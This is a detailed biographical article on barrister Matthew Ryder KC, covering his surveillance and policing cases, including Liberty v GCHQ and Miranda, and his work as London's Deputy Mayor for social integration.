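# Matthew Ryder KC: barrister, Deputy Mayor of London and author of the 2022 biometrics review

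## Training, call to the Bar and appointment as Queen's Counsel

Matthew Ryder KC is an English barrister who works on crime, policing, surveillance and human rights. His clients have included the parents of Stephen Lawrence, a Black teenager murdered in London in 1993, and organisations that challenged the surveillance Edward Snowden revealed. From October 2016 to November 2018 he was London's first Deputy Mayor for Social Integration, Social Mobility and Community Engagement. He then led an independent legal review of how England and Wales govern biometric data, which is personal data that can identify people from their bodies or behaviour, such as fingerprints, DNA or facial images. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body that studies data and AI, commissioned the review in January 2020 and published it in June 2022.

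Ryder comes from north London, the son of a Jamaican mother and a British father. He went to Christ's College, a non-selective state school, and Emmanuel College, Cambridge, where he read law from 1986 to 1989. His entry in the Legal 500 guide to lawyers, *Matthew Ryder*, lists the school and the Cambridge college, using text supplied by his chambers.

At Cambridge, Ryder helped to found the Group to Encourage Ethnic Minority Applications (GEEMA), a joint venture between students and the colleges that began in 1989 and grew out of the Cambridge Black Students' Caucus. He told the University of Cambridge (2009), for an article on the scheme's twentieth year, that the aim was to make the university "more accessible and less intimidating to those coming behind ...". GEEMA ran open days and summer schools for students from ethnic minorities, and its organisers visited schools. In 1990 Cambridge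 admitted 158 home students from ethnic minorities, 5.5 per cent of those whose ethnicity it knew. In 2008 it admitted 448, or 15.5 per cent. The university gives GEEMA much of the credit and may be right, but Britain's ethnic minority population also grew over those years, and the admissions totals don't show how much each contributed.

He kept up this sort of work after he became a lawyer. According to Matrix Chambers' profile *Matthew Ryder KC*, he founded a charity basketball event in Brixton and ran it from 1996 to 2003. From 2008 to 2010, it says, he was one of 20 national role models whom the government chose to talk to Black boys and young men about social mobility.

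Ryder's first legal job was with a legal aid firm in Harlesden, north-west London, according to the Mayor of London's *Sadiq Khan appoints Deputy Mayor to lead on social integration* (2016). Legal aid is public funding for people who cannot afford a lawyer. The announcement gives no dates for the job, but he probably held it between his degree and his call to the Bar.

Gray's Inn called Ryder to the Bar in 1992. Only the four Inns of Court in London can make someone a barrister, which they term a "call". A new barrister trains under an experienced one and then usually looks for a place in chambers, a group of self-employed barristers who share premises and staff. They are not partners and do not pool their profits, so two members of the same chambers can appear against each other. Neither Matrix nor Legal 500 names the chambers from which Ryder practised in the 1990s.

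Several years into practice, he took a master's degree in law at Columbia University in New York, finishing in 1998, and qualified at the New York Bar. Matrix Chambers dates that qualification to 1998 and Legal 500 to 1999. Both may be right, since New York holds its main bar examination in July and admits successful candidates some months later. The Africa Soft Power Project's short biography, *Matthew Ryder*, says he studied at Columbia before he qualified as a lawyer. That can only be true of his New York qualification, because he had been an English barrister for about six years when he finished the degree.

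### Matrix Chambers and the Human Rights Act

Ryder has practised at Matrix since it opened in 2000. *A change of order at the Bar* (Tsang, 2000) reported that Matrix started work in early May with a group of prominent human rights barristers whom its organisers had headhunted. The timing was linked to the Human Rights Act, which Parliament passed in 1998 but which did not come fully into force until October 2000. Few lawyers knew much about the Act in the interval. One of the founders recalled in *Jessica Simor*, an interview with the law reform charity JUSTICE, that those who did came to know each other well, and that Matrix grew out of that circle.

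Verkaik (2000), in *Cherie's chambers in race for Euro law millions*, reported that the human rights work about to arrive was worth an estimated £100 million and that Matrix had 32 barristers by August. The senior clerk of a rival chambers complained to him that human rights is "not a discipline in itself". That is a fair description of the law, and Ryder's career supports it. He is a criminal and police lawyer, and the human rights arguments come up within criminal trials, claims against the police and challenges to surveillance.

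A case from before the Act shows what it changed. In the late 1970s James Malone, an antiques dealer on trial for handling stolen goods, learned that the police had tapped his telephone. He sued, but in 1979 an English judge ruled against him, essentially because no English law forbade the tapping. Malone had to take his complaint to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, which applies the European Convention on Human Rights, and he won there in 1984. The Human Rights Act lets people make that kind of argument in British courts. Under the Act, a public authority such as a police force acts unlawfully if it breaches a Convention right, unless an Act of Parliament leaves it no choice. Courts must also interpret legislation compatibly with those rights as far as they can. Where they cannot, the higher courts may declare the legislation incompatible, but it stays in force unless Parliament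 or ministers change it.

Surveillance cases usually involve Article 8, which protects private and family life, the home and correspondence. A public authority may interfere with this right if the interference is "in accordance with the law" and "necessary in a democratic society" for listed purposes such as national security, public safety or the prevention of crime. Once a claimant has shown an interference, most of the argument is about whether it meets those two conditions.

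One question is whether the interference passes the legality test. It must have a basis in domestic law, and the rules must be accessible, so that people can find them, and foreseeable, so that people can work out (with a lawyer's help if necessary) when the authorities may act. The rules must also contain safeguards against arbitrary use. In Malone's case, the Strasbourg court accepted that foreseeability does not require telling a suspect when the police will be listening, but held that the law must make clear in what circumstances and on what conditions they may listen. English law in the 1970s did not do this, so Malone won on that ground, and the court did not have to decide whether tapping his telephone had been justified.

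The other question is proportionality. The Supreme Court set out the usual form of the test in *Bank Mellat v HM Treasury* (2013), in four steps:

- whether the aim is important enough to justify limiting a fundamental right;
- whether the measure has a rational connection to that aim;
- whether a less intrusive measure would have done the job without unacceptably compromising the aim;
- whether the harm to the person's rights outweighs the good the measure is likely to do.

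Suppose an Act says that the police may copy the phone of anyone they arrest, and a published code sets out who must authorise the copying and when the police must delete the data. An officer arrests a woman for breaking a shop window. Three people saw her do it and a camera filmed it. The officer gets the authorisation and copies eleven years of her messages. The copying passes the legality test because the Act allows it, the rules are clear and the officer has followed them. But it is disproportionate, and therefore unlawful, because the messages could add next to nothing to the case about the window. If there were no code, nobody outside the police could tell when officers would copy a phone or how long they would keep the data. The copying would then fail the legality test, even if the officer had copied only one relevant message.

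The difference matters to a lawyer choosing how to argue a case. A finding that one use of a power was disproportionate may help only the person who brought the claim. If the rules themselves fail the legality test, everyone subject to them has the same complaint.

### Books and the UKSC Blog

Ryder's published work from these years concerns the overlap between criminal law and police powers. Matrix Chambers credits him as co-author of two books. The first is the second edition of *Human Rights and Criminal Justice*, a practitioners' text that explains the Convention principles and their effect on criminal offences and procedure. A library catalogue entry for that edition lists Emmerson, Ashworth and Macdonald (2007) but not Ryder, so he was more likely a contributor than a principal author.

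The other book is a *Blackstone's Guide* to the Serious Organised Crime and Police Act 2005. Guides in this series explain new statutes to the lawyers who will use them. The Act created a national agency against organised crime, extended the power of arrest without warrant to every offence, provided the arrest is necessary, and restricted demonstrations around Parliament.

In 2009 he was also an early author on the UKSC Blog, which reports and comments on the work of the UK Supreme Court. The court replaced the Law Lords as the country's highest court of appeal that October. Moore (2009) announced the blog in *New United Kingdom Supreme Court Blog launched* the day after the court's first session and described it as a venture of barristers at Matrix and solicitors at Olswang.

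Sources differ on whether Ryder co-founded the UKSC Blog. Matrix calls him a co-founder and its criminal editor, while infolaw's *The UKSC Blog* names the founders as Dan Tench of Olswang and Hugh Tomlinson of Matrix. The blog itself attributes its creation to "the authors below" and lists Ryder among them, but the list also includes solicitors who qualified in 2020 and 2021, so it doesn't establish who the founders were.

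### Silk and the recordership

Ryder became Queen's Counsel in 2010. The title, which changed to King's Counsel with the change of monarch in September 2022, is a senior rank for leading advocates. Lawyers call it "silk", after the gown its holders wear. Holders stay in practice and generally lead more demanding cases, assisted by a junior barrister.

The way Queen's Counsel were chosen had changed not long before. In 2000, Tsang wrote of the "secret soundings" the Lord Chancellor's Department used to choose them. The Bar Council and the Law Society, which represent barristers and solicitors, designed a new process that the government approved in 2004. Lawyers now apply, pay a fee and name people who have seen their work. An independent panel considers the evidence and recommends candidates to the Lord Chancellor, who advises the monarch.

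KC Appointments' *129 Queen's Counsel Announced* describes the round in which Ryder was appointed. Applications closed in April 2009. The panel took evidence from some 1,700 assessors, interviewed 226 of the 275 applicants and judged every applicant on five criteria: knowledge and use of the law, spoken and written advocacy, teamwork, attention to diversity, and integrity. It submitted its recommendations that December, and 129 applicants (47 per cent) succeeded. Of the 35 who declared an ethnic origin other than white, 17 (49 per cent) succeeded, compared with 27 per cent in the previous competition, though the earlier figure represents only four appointments. Counsel (2010), a magazine for barristers, dates the announcement to 26 February 2010. The Gazette, the official journal of record, listed Matthew Conrad Ryder among the new Queen's Counsel on 25 March.

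Around the same time he became a Recorder of the Crown Court, which tries the more serious criminal cases in England and Wales. A Recorder is a practising lawyer who sits part-time as a judge. His Matrix profile gives the year as both 2009 and 2010, and Legal 500 gives 2010.

Matrix Chambers also describes his appointment as silk as recognition in "both civil and criminal fields". In its announcement, the panel stresses a common standard for all applicants and gives no breakdown by area of law, but the chambers' phrase is a reasonable description of what he does. The combination is uncommon, since most barristers settle on one side or the other. A single police operation can produce both kinds of work. If officers search a house on a defective warrant, the occupier may stand trial on what they found and ask the judge to exclude it, ask the High Court to quash the warrant, and sue for damages.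 Ryder takes all of these kinds of case.

The lawyers' directories describe his practice in much the same way. They rank barristers partly on comments from solicitors and others who have worked with them. Chambers reprint the favourable comments, so the praise is less informative than the practice areas the directories list him under. The 2025 edition of *Chambers & Partners* lists him under crime, police law, and civil liberties and human rights. One comment in the 2022 edition is more specific than most: "For tech surveillance work, he is a go-to."

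## Cases on undercover policing, police powers and state surveillance

Most of Ryder's surveillance cases date from 2013, when Edward Snowden's documents became public. In much of his earlier work, he acted against the police for bereaved families or for protesters whose groups undercover officers had infiltrated.

Ryder represented Ian Tomlinson's family at the 2011 inquest into his death. Tomlinson, a newspaper seller, was walking home through the G20 protests in the City of London on 1 April 2009 when a constable, Simon Harwood, hit him with a baton and pushed him to the ground. He collapsed and died soon afterwards. The first pathologist blamed a heart attack, but later ones found internal bleeding. In 2010 prosecutors decided not to charge Harwood because the medical experts disagreed. The inquest let the family's lawyers question witnesses, though it could not convict anyone, and in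 May 2011 the jury returned a verdict of unlawful killing. Prosecutors then charged Harwood with manslaughter. A different jury acquitted him the following year, although the standard of proof was the same in both proceedings. The Metropolitan Police dismissed him, and in 2013 it apologised to the family and settled their claim.

It is less clear what Ryder did for the parents of Stephen Lawrence. His Matrix Chambers profile does not mention them, and the murder led to two decades of proceedings, including a failed private prosecution, an inquest, a public inquiry, a civil claim against the police and, in 2012, the conviction of two of the killers. The case also changed how Britain dealt with undercover policing. In 2013 a former undercover officer said his superiors had wanted information to discredit the Lawrence family. The next year, a review found that another officer had been close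 to the family's campaign, and the Home Secretary announced a public inquiry.

### Convictions and undercover officers

By then Ryder had acted in *R v Barkshire* (2011), an appeal by 20 climate protesters. In April 2009 police arrested 114 people at a school in Nottingham, the night before some of them meant to occupy a coal-fired power station at Ratcliffe-on-Soar. At their trial, the 20 admitted the plan but argued necessity, saying they were trying to prevent deaths from climate change. The jury convicted them of conspiring to commit aggravated trespass.

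Prosecutors must give the defence any material that might help it. In this case they had not handed over secret recordings that an undercover officer, Mark Kennedy, had made of the protesters' briefings, and the recordings could have supported the necessity defence. The Court of Appeal quashed all 20 convictions because the jury had convicted without hearing evidence it should have heard. The court did not decide whether the defence would have succeeded.

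Matrix Chambers credits Ryder with overturning more than 50 convictions because of prosecuting authorities' errors over undercover policing. *Barkshire* overturned 20 convictions. In 2014 the Court of Appeal quashed the convictions of 29 protesters who had stopped a coal train on its way to Drax power station, where Kennedy's role as an undercover officer had again not been disclosed. The two appeals total 49 convictions, so Matrix's figure probably includes both.

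At the Undercover Policing Inquiry, which began work in 2015, Ryder has represented the anti-apartheid campaigners Ernest Rodker, Jonathan Rosenhead and Peter Hain, who later became a Labour cabinet minister. In 1972 police arrested Rodker, Rosenhead and others for blocking a coach taking the England rugby team to the airport for a tour of South Africa. They also arrested an undercover officer, who went through the court case under his false name. Much the same failing occurred nearly forty years later in *Barkshire*. The inquiry's chairman, Sir John Mitting, concluded in a 2023 interim report that the officer's squad had not been justified in using such methods in its early years.

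Ryder has also worked at the International Criminal Court in The Hague, according to his profile, which does not name the case.

### Liberty and others v GCHQ

Snowden had been a contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA). His documents described two American programmes: Prism, which obtained communications from internet companies, and Upstream, which collected them from cables. They also described Tempora, under which GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, tapped fibre-optic cables and stored huge volumes of the data they carried. Between June and December 2013, ten human rights organisations complained to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance by the intelligence agencies and other public bodies. Ryder was lead counsel for Liberty, a British civil liberties group, and for a group of overseas organisations that included the American Civil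 Liberties Union.

The government would neither confirm nor deny that Tempora existed, and none of the claimants could show that anyone had read their emails. The tribunal therefore assumed that the agencies had intercepted the claimants' communications, or received them from the NSA, and decided whether the rules met the Convention's standards. This let it hold five days of argument in public in July 2014. It also held closed hearings, which the claimants could not attend, to examine the agencies' internal rules. At those hearings an independent barrister, counsel to the tribunal, made the points the claimants would have wanted to make.

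One half of the case concerned intelligence sharing. The Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000 (RIPA) set out when British agencies could intercept communications, but it did not apply when they received communications the NSA had intercepted. An email between two people in Britain may travel through the United States. The claimants said that if the NSA intercepted it and passed it to British agencies, no published rules controlled what happened next, so the arrangement failed the legality test.

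The government's counsel, James Eadie, replied that general statutes already limited what the agencies could obtain and disclose. He said the agencies also had detailed internal rules, but that publishing them in full would harm national security. He added that a parliamentary committee and an independent commissioner supervised the agencies. He also argued that agencies trying to stop a bomb plot could not sensibly treat intercepted messages differently from other foreign intelligence.

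Four barristers shared the claimants' argument, and Dan Squires, for Privacy International, presented most of this part of it. According to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal's *Liberty v The Government Communications Headquarters & Others* (2014), Ryder added that RIPA already had a category for copies identifiable on their face as the product of interception, so separating them from other intelligence was feasible. He also said that British analysts would store and use an NSA intercept just as they would one of their own.

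The tribunal did not apply the full Strasbourg requirements for interception to sharing. It required only that rules exist, that the public know they exist and have an adequate indication of what is in them, and that someone oversee them. After the closed hearings, the government agreed to publish a summary of its rules. Under them, agencies could request raw intercepts from abroad only if a RIPA warrant already covered the communications or, exceptionally, if the Secretary of State personally approved the request, and they had to handle whatever they received under RIPA's safeguards. With that summary public, the tribunal ruled in December 2014 that the sharing regime was lawful, apart from a gap in the safeguards for the exceptional requests, none of which had ever been made.

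The other half of the case concerned bulk interception in Britain. Under section 8(4) of RIPA, a minister could authorise the interception of "external" communications without naming a target. The claimants argued that nobody could reliably tell external messages from internal ones, that the safeguards were too weak and that the scheme discriminated against people outside Britain. The tribunal rejected all these arguments. Ryder also argued that campaigning organisations deserve the same protection as journalists under Article 10 of the Convention, which protects freedom of expression, so a judge should have to approve interception of their material in advance. The tribunal replied that with untargeted interception nobody could know beforehand whose material would be intercepted. When he asked in November for the agencies' policies on confidential material from such organisations, the tribunal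 told him he had raised the matter "far too late".

The December ruling left open the question of whether the sharing regime had been lawful before the government published its summary. Ryder relied on the tribunal's own reasoning. He submitted that because it had found the rules accessible only "by reference to the Disclosures", the regime could not have been in accordance with the law without them. The government called this a non sequitur, arguing that being able to publish more did not make it unlawful to have published less. In *Liberty & Others v Secretary of State for Foreign and Commonwealth Affairs* (2015), the Investigatory Powers Tribunal answered Ryder's submission with "We agree." On 6 February 2015 it declared, in words largely taken from his draft, that the regime had breached Articles 8 or 10 until December 2014 "but now complies".

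*Liberty and others vs. GCHQ and others* (Bernal) records that this was the first complaint against the intelligence services that the tribunal had upheld in its fifteen years. But Simonsen (2015) called it "a hollow victory" in *The Investigatory Powers Tribunal and the rule of law*. She has a point, because the agencies had broken the law by keeping their rules secret, and they put this right by publishing a summary during the case, without having to change how they worked. Ryder had also limited the declaration he sought to intelligence sharing, and the tribunal took the opportunity to confirm that bulk interception had been lawful all along.

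Still, the claimants got more than the declaration. The government later added a chapter on intelligence sharing to its published code on interception. The Investigatory Powers Tribunal also considered whether the agencies had mishandled the claimants' own communications. Its *Amended Open Determination* (2015) records that GCHQ had kept some of Amnesty International's emails for longer than its own rules allowed, and had failed to follow its procedure for selecting communications of the Legal Resources Centre in South Africa, one of the organisations for which Ryder was lead counsel.

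The ten organisations then took the case to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, which joined it to two others. The court's first judgment, *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2018), lists Ryder among the applicants' counsel at the hearing in November 2017, when he was also Deputy Mayor of London. Dinah Rose and Helen Mountfield addressed the court for the applicants. *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2021) no longer lists him among counsel at the July 2019 hearing before the Grand Chamber, the court's most senior panel.

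The final judgment, in May 2021, was nearly the reverse of the tribunal's. The European Court of Human Rights' *UK surveillance regime* (2021), a summary for the press, sets out the result. On bulk interception, which the tribunal had approved, the Grand Chamber unanimously found breaches of Articles 8 and 10. States may intercept in bulk, it held, but they need safeguards at every stage, and the British scheme lacked three:

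- nobody independent of the government authorised the warrants;
- applications for warrants did not include the categories of search term that analysts would use;
- staff could use search terms tied to an individual, such as an email address, without prior internal approval.

The scheme also gave confidential journalistic material too little protection. The Grand Chamber found no breach on intelligence sharing, the issue the claimants had won in 2015, by 12 votes to 5. It was satisfied that British law contained clear and detailed rules. These by then included the published chapter that had resulted from the tribunal case, so the claimants' earlier win had in effect helped the government to defend the regime in Strasbourg.

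The judgment concerned only the 2000 Act, and Parliament had already replaced the relevant parts with the Investigatory Powers Act 2016. That Act dealt with the first of the three defects by requiring a judicial commissioner to approve a minister's decision to issue an interception warrant.

### Beghal, Miranda and the power to stop travellers

Ryder's other major cases from these years were about Schedule 7 to the Terrorism Act 2000. It lets police at ports and airports stop and question travellers, without grounds for suspicion, to find out whether they appear to be involved in terrorism. Travellers who refuse to answer or to hand over documents on request commit a crime.

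Ryder argued Sylvie Beghal's appeal in *Beghal v Director of Public Prosecutions*. Police had stopped her at East Midlands Airport in January 2011 on her way back from visiting her husband, who was in custody in France over terrorism offences, and she refused to answer most of their questions. She contended that the power to stop and question her was too broad to meet the legality test. The Supreme Court ruled against her in July 2015, with one judge dissenting. Lord Hughes listed ten safeguards that he thought sufficient, including specially trained officers, time limits on questioning, access to a solicitor, judicial review and continuous scrutiny by an Independent Reviewer. In February 2019 the European Court of Human Rights found a breach of Article 8, because the power was too loosely defined and its safeguards were inadequate. It was judging the rules as they stood in 2011, which Parliament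 had since tightened, partly by cutting the maximum detention from nine hours to six.

David Miranda was the husband of Glenn Greenwald, one of the journalists to whom Snowden had given his documents. In August 2013 he travelled from Rio de Janeiro to Berlin to meet another, Laura Poitras. He was carrying encrypted files from the Snowden material on his way home when police stopped him on 18 August as he changed planes at Heathrow. They questioned him, held him for nine hours, the maximum then allowed, and took his storage devices. A government witness said one hard drive contained about 58,000 highly classified British intelligence documents.

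The Court of Appeal's *Miranda v SSHD* (2016) describes how the stop came about. MI5, the domestic intelligence service, had asked the police to use Schedule 7. In the form's box for confirming that the purpose was to find out whether the traveller was involved in terrorism, MI5 had written "Not Applicable". Elsewhere on the form, it referred to likely "espionage activity". An officer saw that this did not fit the power, and the police sent the form back. They accepted the next version, in which MI5 asserted that Miranda was knowingly carrying material whose release would endanger lives, that its disclosure was meant to influence a government, and that this made the disclosure terrorism.

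Miranda applied for judicial review three days after the stop. In February 2014 the High Court rejected his claim on every point, and Ryder took five grounds to the Court of Appeal.

The first two concerned the purpose of the stop. Ryder argued that the police had really been serving MI5's purposes and that, in any case, carrying documents for a journalist could not be terrorism. The Court of Appeal rejected the argument about purpose. It held that the police had shown independent judgment by sending the form back, and that MI5's interest in the outcome did not make the police's purpose improper.

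He did better on the meaning of terrorism. The High Court had read the Act literally, so the definition covered anyone who endangered life, even accidentally, while acting to advance a political cause and influence the government. Ryder gave the example of junior doctors who put up a sign protesting about health policy and fix it so badly that it endangers a passer-by, which would make them terrorists on the literal reading. The Court of Appeal largely accepted his argument and held that the person must intend to endanger life or be reckless about it. But this did not win Miranda the case, because officers may use Schedule 7 merely to find out whether someone might be involved in terrorism, and the stop met that low threshold even on the narrower definition.

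Ryder then argued that the stop was disproportionate. He said that the danger was only theoretical, because nobody had shown that Miranda or the journalists would publish anything that put lives at risk, and that the police could have asked a judge for an order to produce the material. The government's witnesses replied that journalists cannot judge what is safe to publish, because a detail that looks harmless may be revealing to someone who has other information. Ryder accepted in argument that judges should defer substantially to the police's assessment of risks to national security, which left him little room to argue. The court ruled that the stop was lawful. It found the government's evidence compelling and agreed with the police that a production order would have been slower and would not have let them question Miranda as they wished.

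The last ground was legality, since Article 10 requires any restriction on expression to be "prescribed by law". Ryder argued that Schedule 7 did not require officers to consider freedom of expression, and that no judge or other independent person had to approve the examination of journalistic material. The Home Secretary's counsel relied on *Beghal* to argue that if the safeguards were adequate for private life, they were also adequate for expression. He added that Miranda's case did not threaten to expose a source, since everyone knew the source was Snowden.

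The court rejected both points. A judge can later declare a traveller's six-hour detention unlawful and award damages, but no ruling can make a journalist's notes confidential again after an officer has wrongly read them, and people who know this may stop talking to journalists. Judicial review after the event was therefore not enough, whether or not the material revealed a source. In January 2016 the three judges unanimously held that the stop power was incompatible with Article 10 as it applied to journalistic material, and left Parliament to provide the safeguard.

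Miranda lost the challenge to his own detention but succeeded in challenging the rules. He lost on proportionality because of the 58,000 secret documents and senior officials' evidence of danger, but those facts were irrelevant to whether the rules gave other journalists any protection.

The government saw no need to rewrite Schedule 7 in response to the ruling because it considered its existing code of practice sufficient. It had revised the code in 2015, after the stop but before the ruling, to tell officers not to examine journalistic material. On its face, that goes further than the court had asked, though a code is easier to change than an Act. Parliament did include independent approval in a separate power, created in 2019, to stop travellers who might be working for hostile states. Officers who want to use confidential journalistic material under that power need authorisation from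 the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, who must be a serving or former senior judge.

### Advice to Parliament and current practice

Matrix Chambers reports that the parliamentary committee that examined the draft Investigatory Powers Bill invited Ryder to speak on digital surveillance. He was still acting against the government over Snowden's disclosures at the time.

Ryder's submissions in court do not reliably show what he thinks, because English barristers must generally take cases in their field whatever their opinion of the client. He has worked on more than one side of disputes about private information, defending journalists charged with phone hacking and prosecuting data protection offences for the Information Commissioner's Office, the privacy regulator. His chambers describes his regular articles for the Guardian and Observer as being about social and cultural issues.

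He has also advised international media and communications companies on encryption, orders to hand over data, and protecting journalists' material. His profile now lists interests in cryptocurrencies and in the use of artificial intelligence, particularly in regulated industries.

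## Deputy Mayor of London, 2016 to 2018

In October 2016 Ryder left full-time practice to become London's first deputy mayor for social integration. Sadiq Khan, a former human rights solicitor who had been elected mayor that May, announced the appointment on 9 September. The Mayor of London's *Matthew Ryder (Past staff)* lists his salary as £130,063.

London's mayor can appoint up to ten deputies, and Khan was the first to fill every post. One must belong to the London Assembly, the elected body that scrutinises the mayor, and that deputy takes over temporarily if the mayor cannot act. The others need not be elected. The mayor gives each deputy a portfolio, so a deputy can do only what the mayor has the power to do. This seriously limited work on social integration. The mayor controls transport and has a large say in housing, planning and policing, but the boroughs run most local services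 and the national government decides immigration policy.

Campaigners had asked for the post before Khan took office. Citizens UK, an alliance of community groups, says in *Four months since the London Citizens Mayoral Assembly* that it called for a deputy mayor for social integration in April 2016. A report for the think tank British Future also recommended one, inspired by the offices for immigrant affairs in American cities. Broadhead treats the appointment as building on that report in *The place of social integration in policy making and practice*, an Oxford assessment of City Hall's work. Khan's predecessor, Boris Johnson, had already put one of his deputies in charge of community cohesion in 2008.

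Ryder admitted at the start that the details of the job were still "a bit fuzzy", according to The Global Legal Post's *Matrix Chambers QC appointed deputy mayor*. His main duties turned out to be getting the other deputy mayors to consider integration in their own work and running City Hall's teams for social policy, community engagement, sport and volunteering.

In October 2017, Ryder brought Gypsy, Roma and Traveller Londoners together with council officers to discuss housing, discrimination and their fears about Brexit. One activist asked for the Mayor's help in putting anti-discrimination posters on the Underground. London Gypsies and Travellers' *Deputy Mayor listens to concerns and fears* (2017) records that Ryder was receptive to a request for more welcoming messages to migrants, and that a meeting with the deputy mayor for education was expected.

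### Diversity and integration

Ryder thought a city could be very diverse and still poorly integrated. According to the Mayor of London's announcement of his appointment, he would use his first months to find reliable ways of measuring integration, so that City Hall could distinguish it from diversity. He was also interested in class and in the widening gaps in income and home ownership among Londoners.

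The announcement cited the Social Integration Commission, an independent inquiry that had reported in 2014 and 2015. It found that Londoners socialised more with people of other ethnic groups than other Britons did, but were "proportionally less integrated" by social grade, ethnicity and age.

Both can be true, because the commission compared people's social contacts with the mix of people around them. In a hypothetical London district, 40 per cent of residents belong to ethnic minorities, and in a hypothetical town, 5 per cent do. If 20 per cent of a white Londoner's contacts are from minorities, that is half the share she would have if she mixed at random. If 4 per cent of a white town resident's contacts are from minorities, that is four-fifths of the share expected from random mixing. The Londoner counts as less integrated, even though her proportion of minority contacts is five times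 as high.

The finding supports Ryder's distinction, but it doesn't show that Londoners are less willing to mix. Some of the difference may come from the size of the groups, since a small minority in a mostly white town has little choice about mixing, while a large one in London can support its own shops, clubs and places of worship.

### The *All of us* strategy

Khan launched *All of us*, the Greater London Authority's social integration strategy, on 16 March 2018. Ryder wrote a foreword and his team did much of the work. *All of us* defines social integration as how far people "positively interact and connect" with those unlike themselves. This depends on how equal people are, what their relationships are like and how far they take part in their communities.

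Earlier British policy had concentrated on contact between people of different ethnicities and nationalities. The strategy used a deliberately broader definition that added age, social class, employment status, sexuality, gender and disability. Ryder's team thought the older approach measured how often people met, but not whether anything came of it. The older approach also gave the impression that integration was a task for particular ethnic or religious groups.

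After he left office, Ryder explained the reasoning in *Firm foundations*, an essay he wrote with Sarah Lyall, City Hall's former social integration manager. They wrote that Khan did not want people to dismiss integration as "only for minorities", as they had dismissed equalities policy in the 1980s and 1990s. They also argued that friendships across social divides were not enough if some of the friends faced discrimination. Their example was the Windrush scandal, in which the government wrongly treated long-settled people, many of them from the Caribbean, as illegal immigrants. Some lost their jobs or were deported. Lyall and Ryder argued that the country was failing to integrate these people, however many white British friends they had.

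Khan had approved the first money in November 2017, more than a year after Ryder's appointment. The Mayor of London's *MD2192 Social Integration Programmes 2017* covered four programmes and allowed up to £420,000 for that financial year, all of it for the first three:

- The London Family Fund received £260,000, most of it for grants to as many as ten projects that brought together parents from different backgrounds. City Hall chose parents because research suggested that people are more open to new kinds of friends when they have a child.
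- ESOL Plus received £100,000 to try new ways of teaching English to speakers of other languages, including classes at work.
- The Workforce Integration Network received £60,000, mainly for research into the employment of young Black men in industries such as construction and technology.
- The Social Integration Design Lab, which was to help boroughs plan services that encourage people to mix, received only staff time in its first year.

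The Mayor of London's *MD2311 Social Integration Budget 2018-19* raised the limit to £675,000 for the following year. London had nearly nine million people, so the two budgets came to about 5p and 8p per person. Sport Unites, a community sports programme announced in the same strategy, was much larger, at several million pounds. But most of the schemes were pilots, and City Hall could only hope that boroughs and employers would copy the ones that worked.

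The employment programme did not fit the strategy's title very neatly, because a strategy for everyone still had to choose whom to help first, and the programme started with young Black men. Among Londoners aged 16 to 24, 32 per cent of Black men were unemployed, compared with 14 per cent of white men. City Hall officials noted the risk that the programme would seem to favour one group when others also faced barriers. They replied, probably rightly, that the evidence for starting with young Black men was strong and that national policy had left a gap.

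### Measures without targets

The strategy set no targets. City Hall said the existing evidence was too "patchy and unclear" to provide a baseline, and that major change would take ten years or more. It published 18 measures instead, most of them from national surveys and official statistics, and promised to update them every year.

Some of the early figures supported Ryder's concern. While 91 per cent of Londoners thought people from different backgrounds got on well, 21 per cent said all their friends were of their own ethnicity, 30 per cent said all had a similar education, and almost a third said all were about their own age. By these figures, age and education divided Londoners' friendships more than ethnicity did, which is a fair argument for widening the policy.

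Ryder had wanted to separate diversity from integration, but the friendship measure doesn't do this. The commission's method at least allowed for an area's diversity. If people chose ten friends at random, a white resident of the town would have a 60 per cent chance of ending up with only white friends, compared with less than 1 per cent in the London district. London's figure could therefore improve just because the city became more diverse, even if Londoners grew less inclined to mix.

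The other measures have problems too. Only five of the 18 concern relationships. Eight concern equality, including exam results, savings and housing costs, which could all improve without any change in people's relationships. One of the five relationship measures is the rate of hate crime, which City Hall treated as a sign of poor integration. City Hall also recognised in the strategy that victims often did not report hate crime, and aimed to give them more confidence in the police. If that worked, recorded hate crime would rise and integration would appear to have got worse.

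City Hall continued this work after Ryder left. It ran its own Survey of Londoners, and in June 2019 the Greater London Authority used the results to revise the list and expand it to 30 measures.

### Results and criticism

The achievements listed in Lyall and Ryder's essay include hundreds of applications to the London Family Fund and employers' interest in the Workforce Integration Network. City Hall's 2018 budget decision likewise cited high demand for grants and good feedback as signs that the programmes were going well. But community groups short of money will apply for most grants, and the number of applications doesn't show whether families later made a wider range of friends.

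They also say Khan's lobbying helped to win compensation and support for Windrush victims, more time for undocumented survivors of the Grenfell Tower fire to settle their immigration status, and the removal of a £65 fee for European citizens who applied to stay after Brexit. The government did make these changes, but many other politicians and campaigners had demanded them, so it is hard to say how much City Hall contributed, or how much of its contribution was Ryder's.

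The Mayor of London's *MD2250 Social Integration Strategy*, which approved the strategy for publication, set an undemanding first expected outcome: that interested organisations would "comment positively" on its vision. Officials also planned proper evaluations of the programmes, due to finish in March 2020. Britain went into its first Covid lockdown that month, which makes it very difficult to attribute later changes in Londoners' social lives to the strategy.

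Broadhead mainly criticises the broad definition. She credits the strategy with promoting integration as a shared responsibility, an idea common in research and policy but often missing in practice. But she thinks it sidelined migration in a city where 38 per cent of residents were born abroad. The American offices that had inspired the post worked mainly with immigrants. A policy about every social division focuses less on newcomers, and Broadhead argues that this made it harder for City Hall to connect its strategy with what it wanted from the government's immigration system.

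A reasonable reply to this is that the strategy does contain detailed work on migration. City Hall and charitable trusts ran the Citizenship and Integration Initiative, which aimed to raise and spend £1 million between 2017 and 2022. City Hall also campaigned against the £973 the government charged to register a child as a British citizen, of which £587 was profit. Broadhead approves of much of the initiative, but she sees its close focus on migrants as evidence of a gap between City Hall's work and the strategy's description of integration. She also notes that City Hall's approval procedures delayed some of the initiative's projects.

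Another criticism concerned which Londoners City Hall was hearing from. The strategy promised to reach a wide range of people through Talk London, City Hall's online forum and survey panel. Four months later, Hoscik (2018), in *City Hall’s online focus group contains too few BME and unemployed Londoners*, reported an audit that found ethnic minority Londoners and social housing tenants significantly underrepresented among the forum's users. Khan approved advertising to recruit more of them. Ryder's teams may not have run the forum, but its membership was a problem for the strategy, which relied on it to hear from people City Hall had overlooked.

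### Race, criminal justice and immigration

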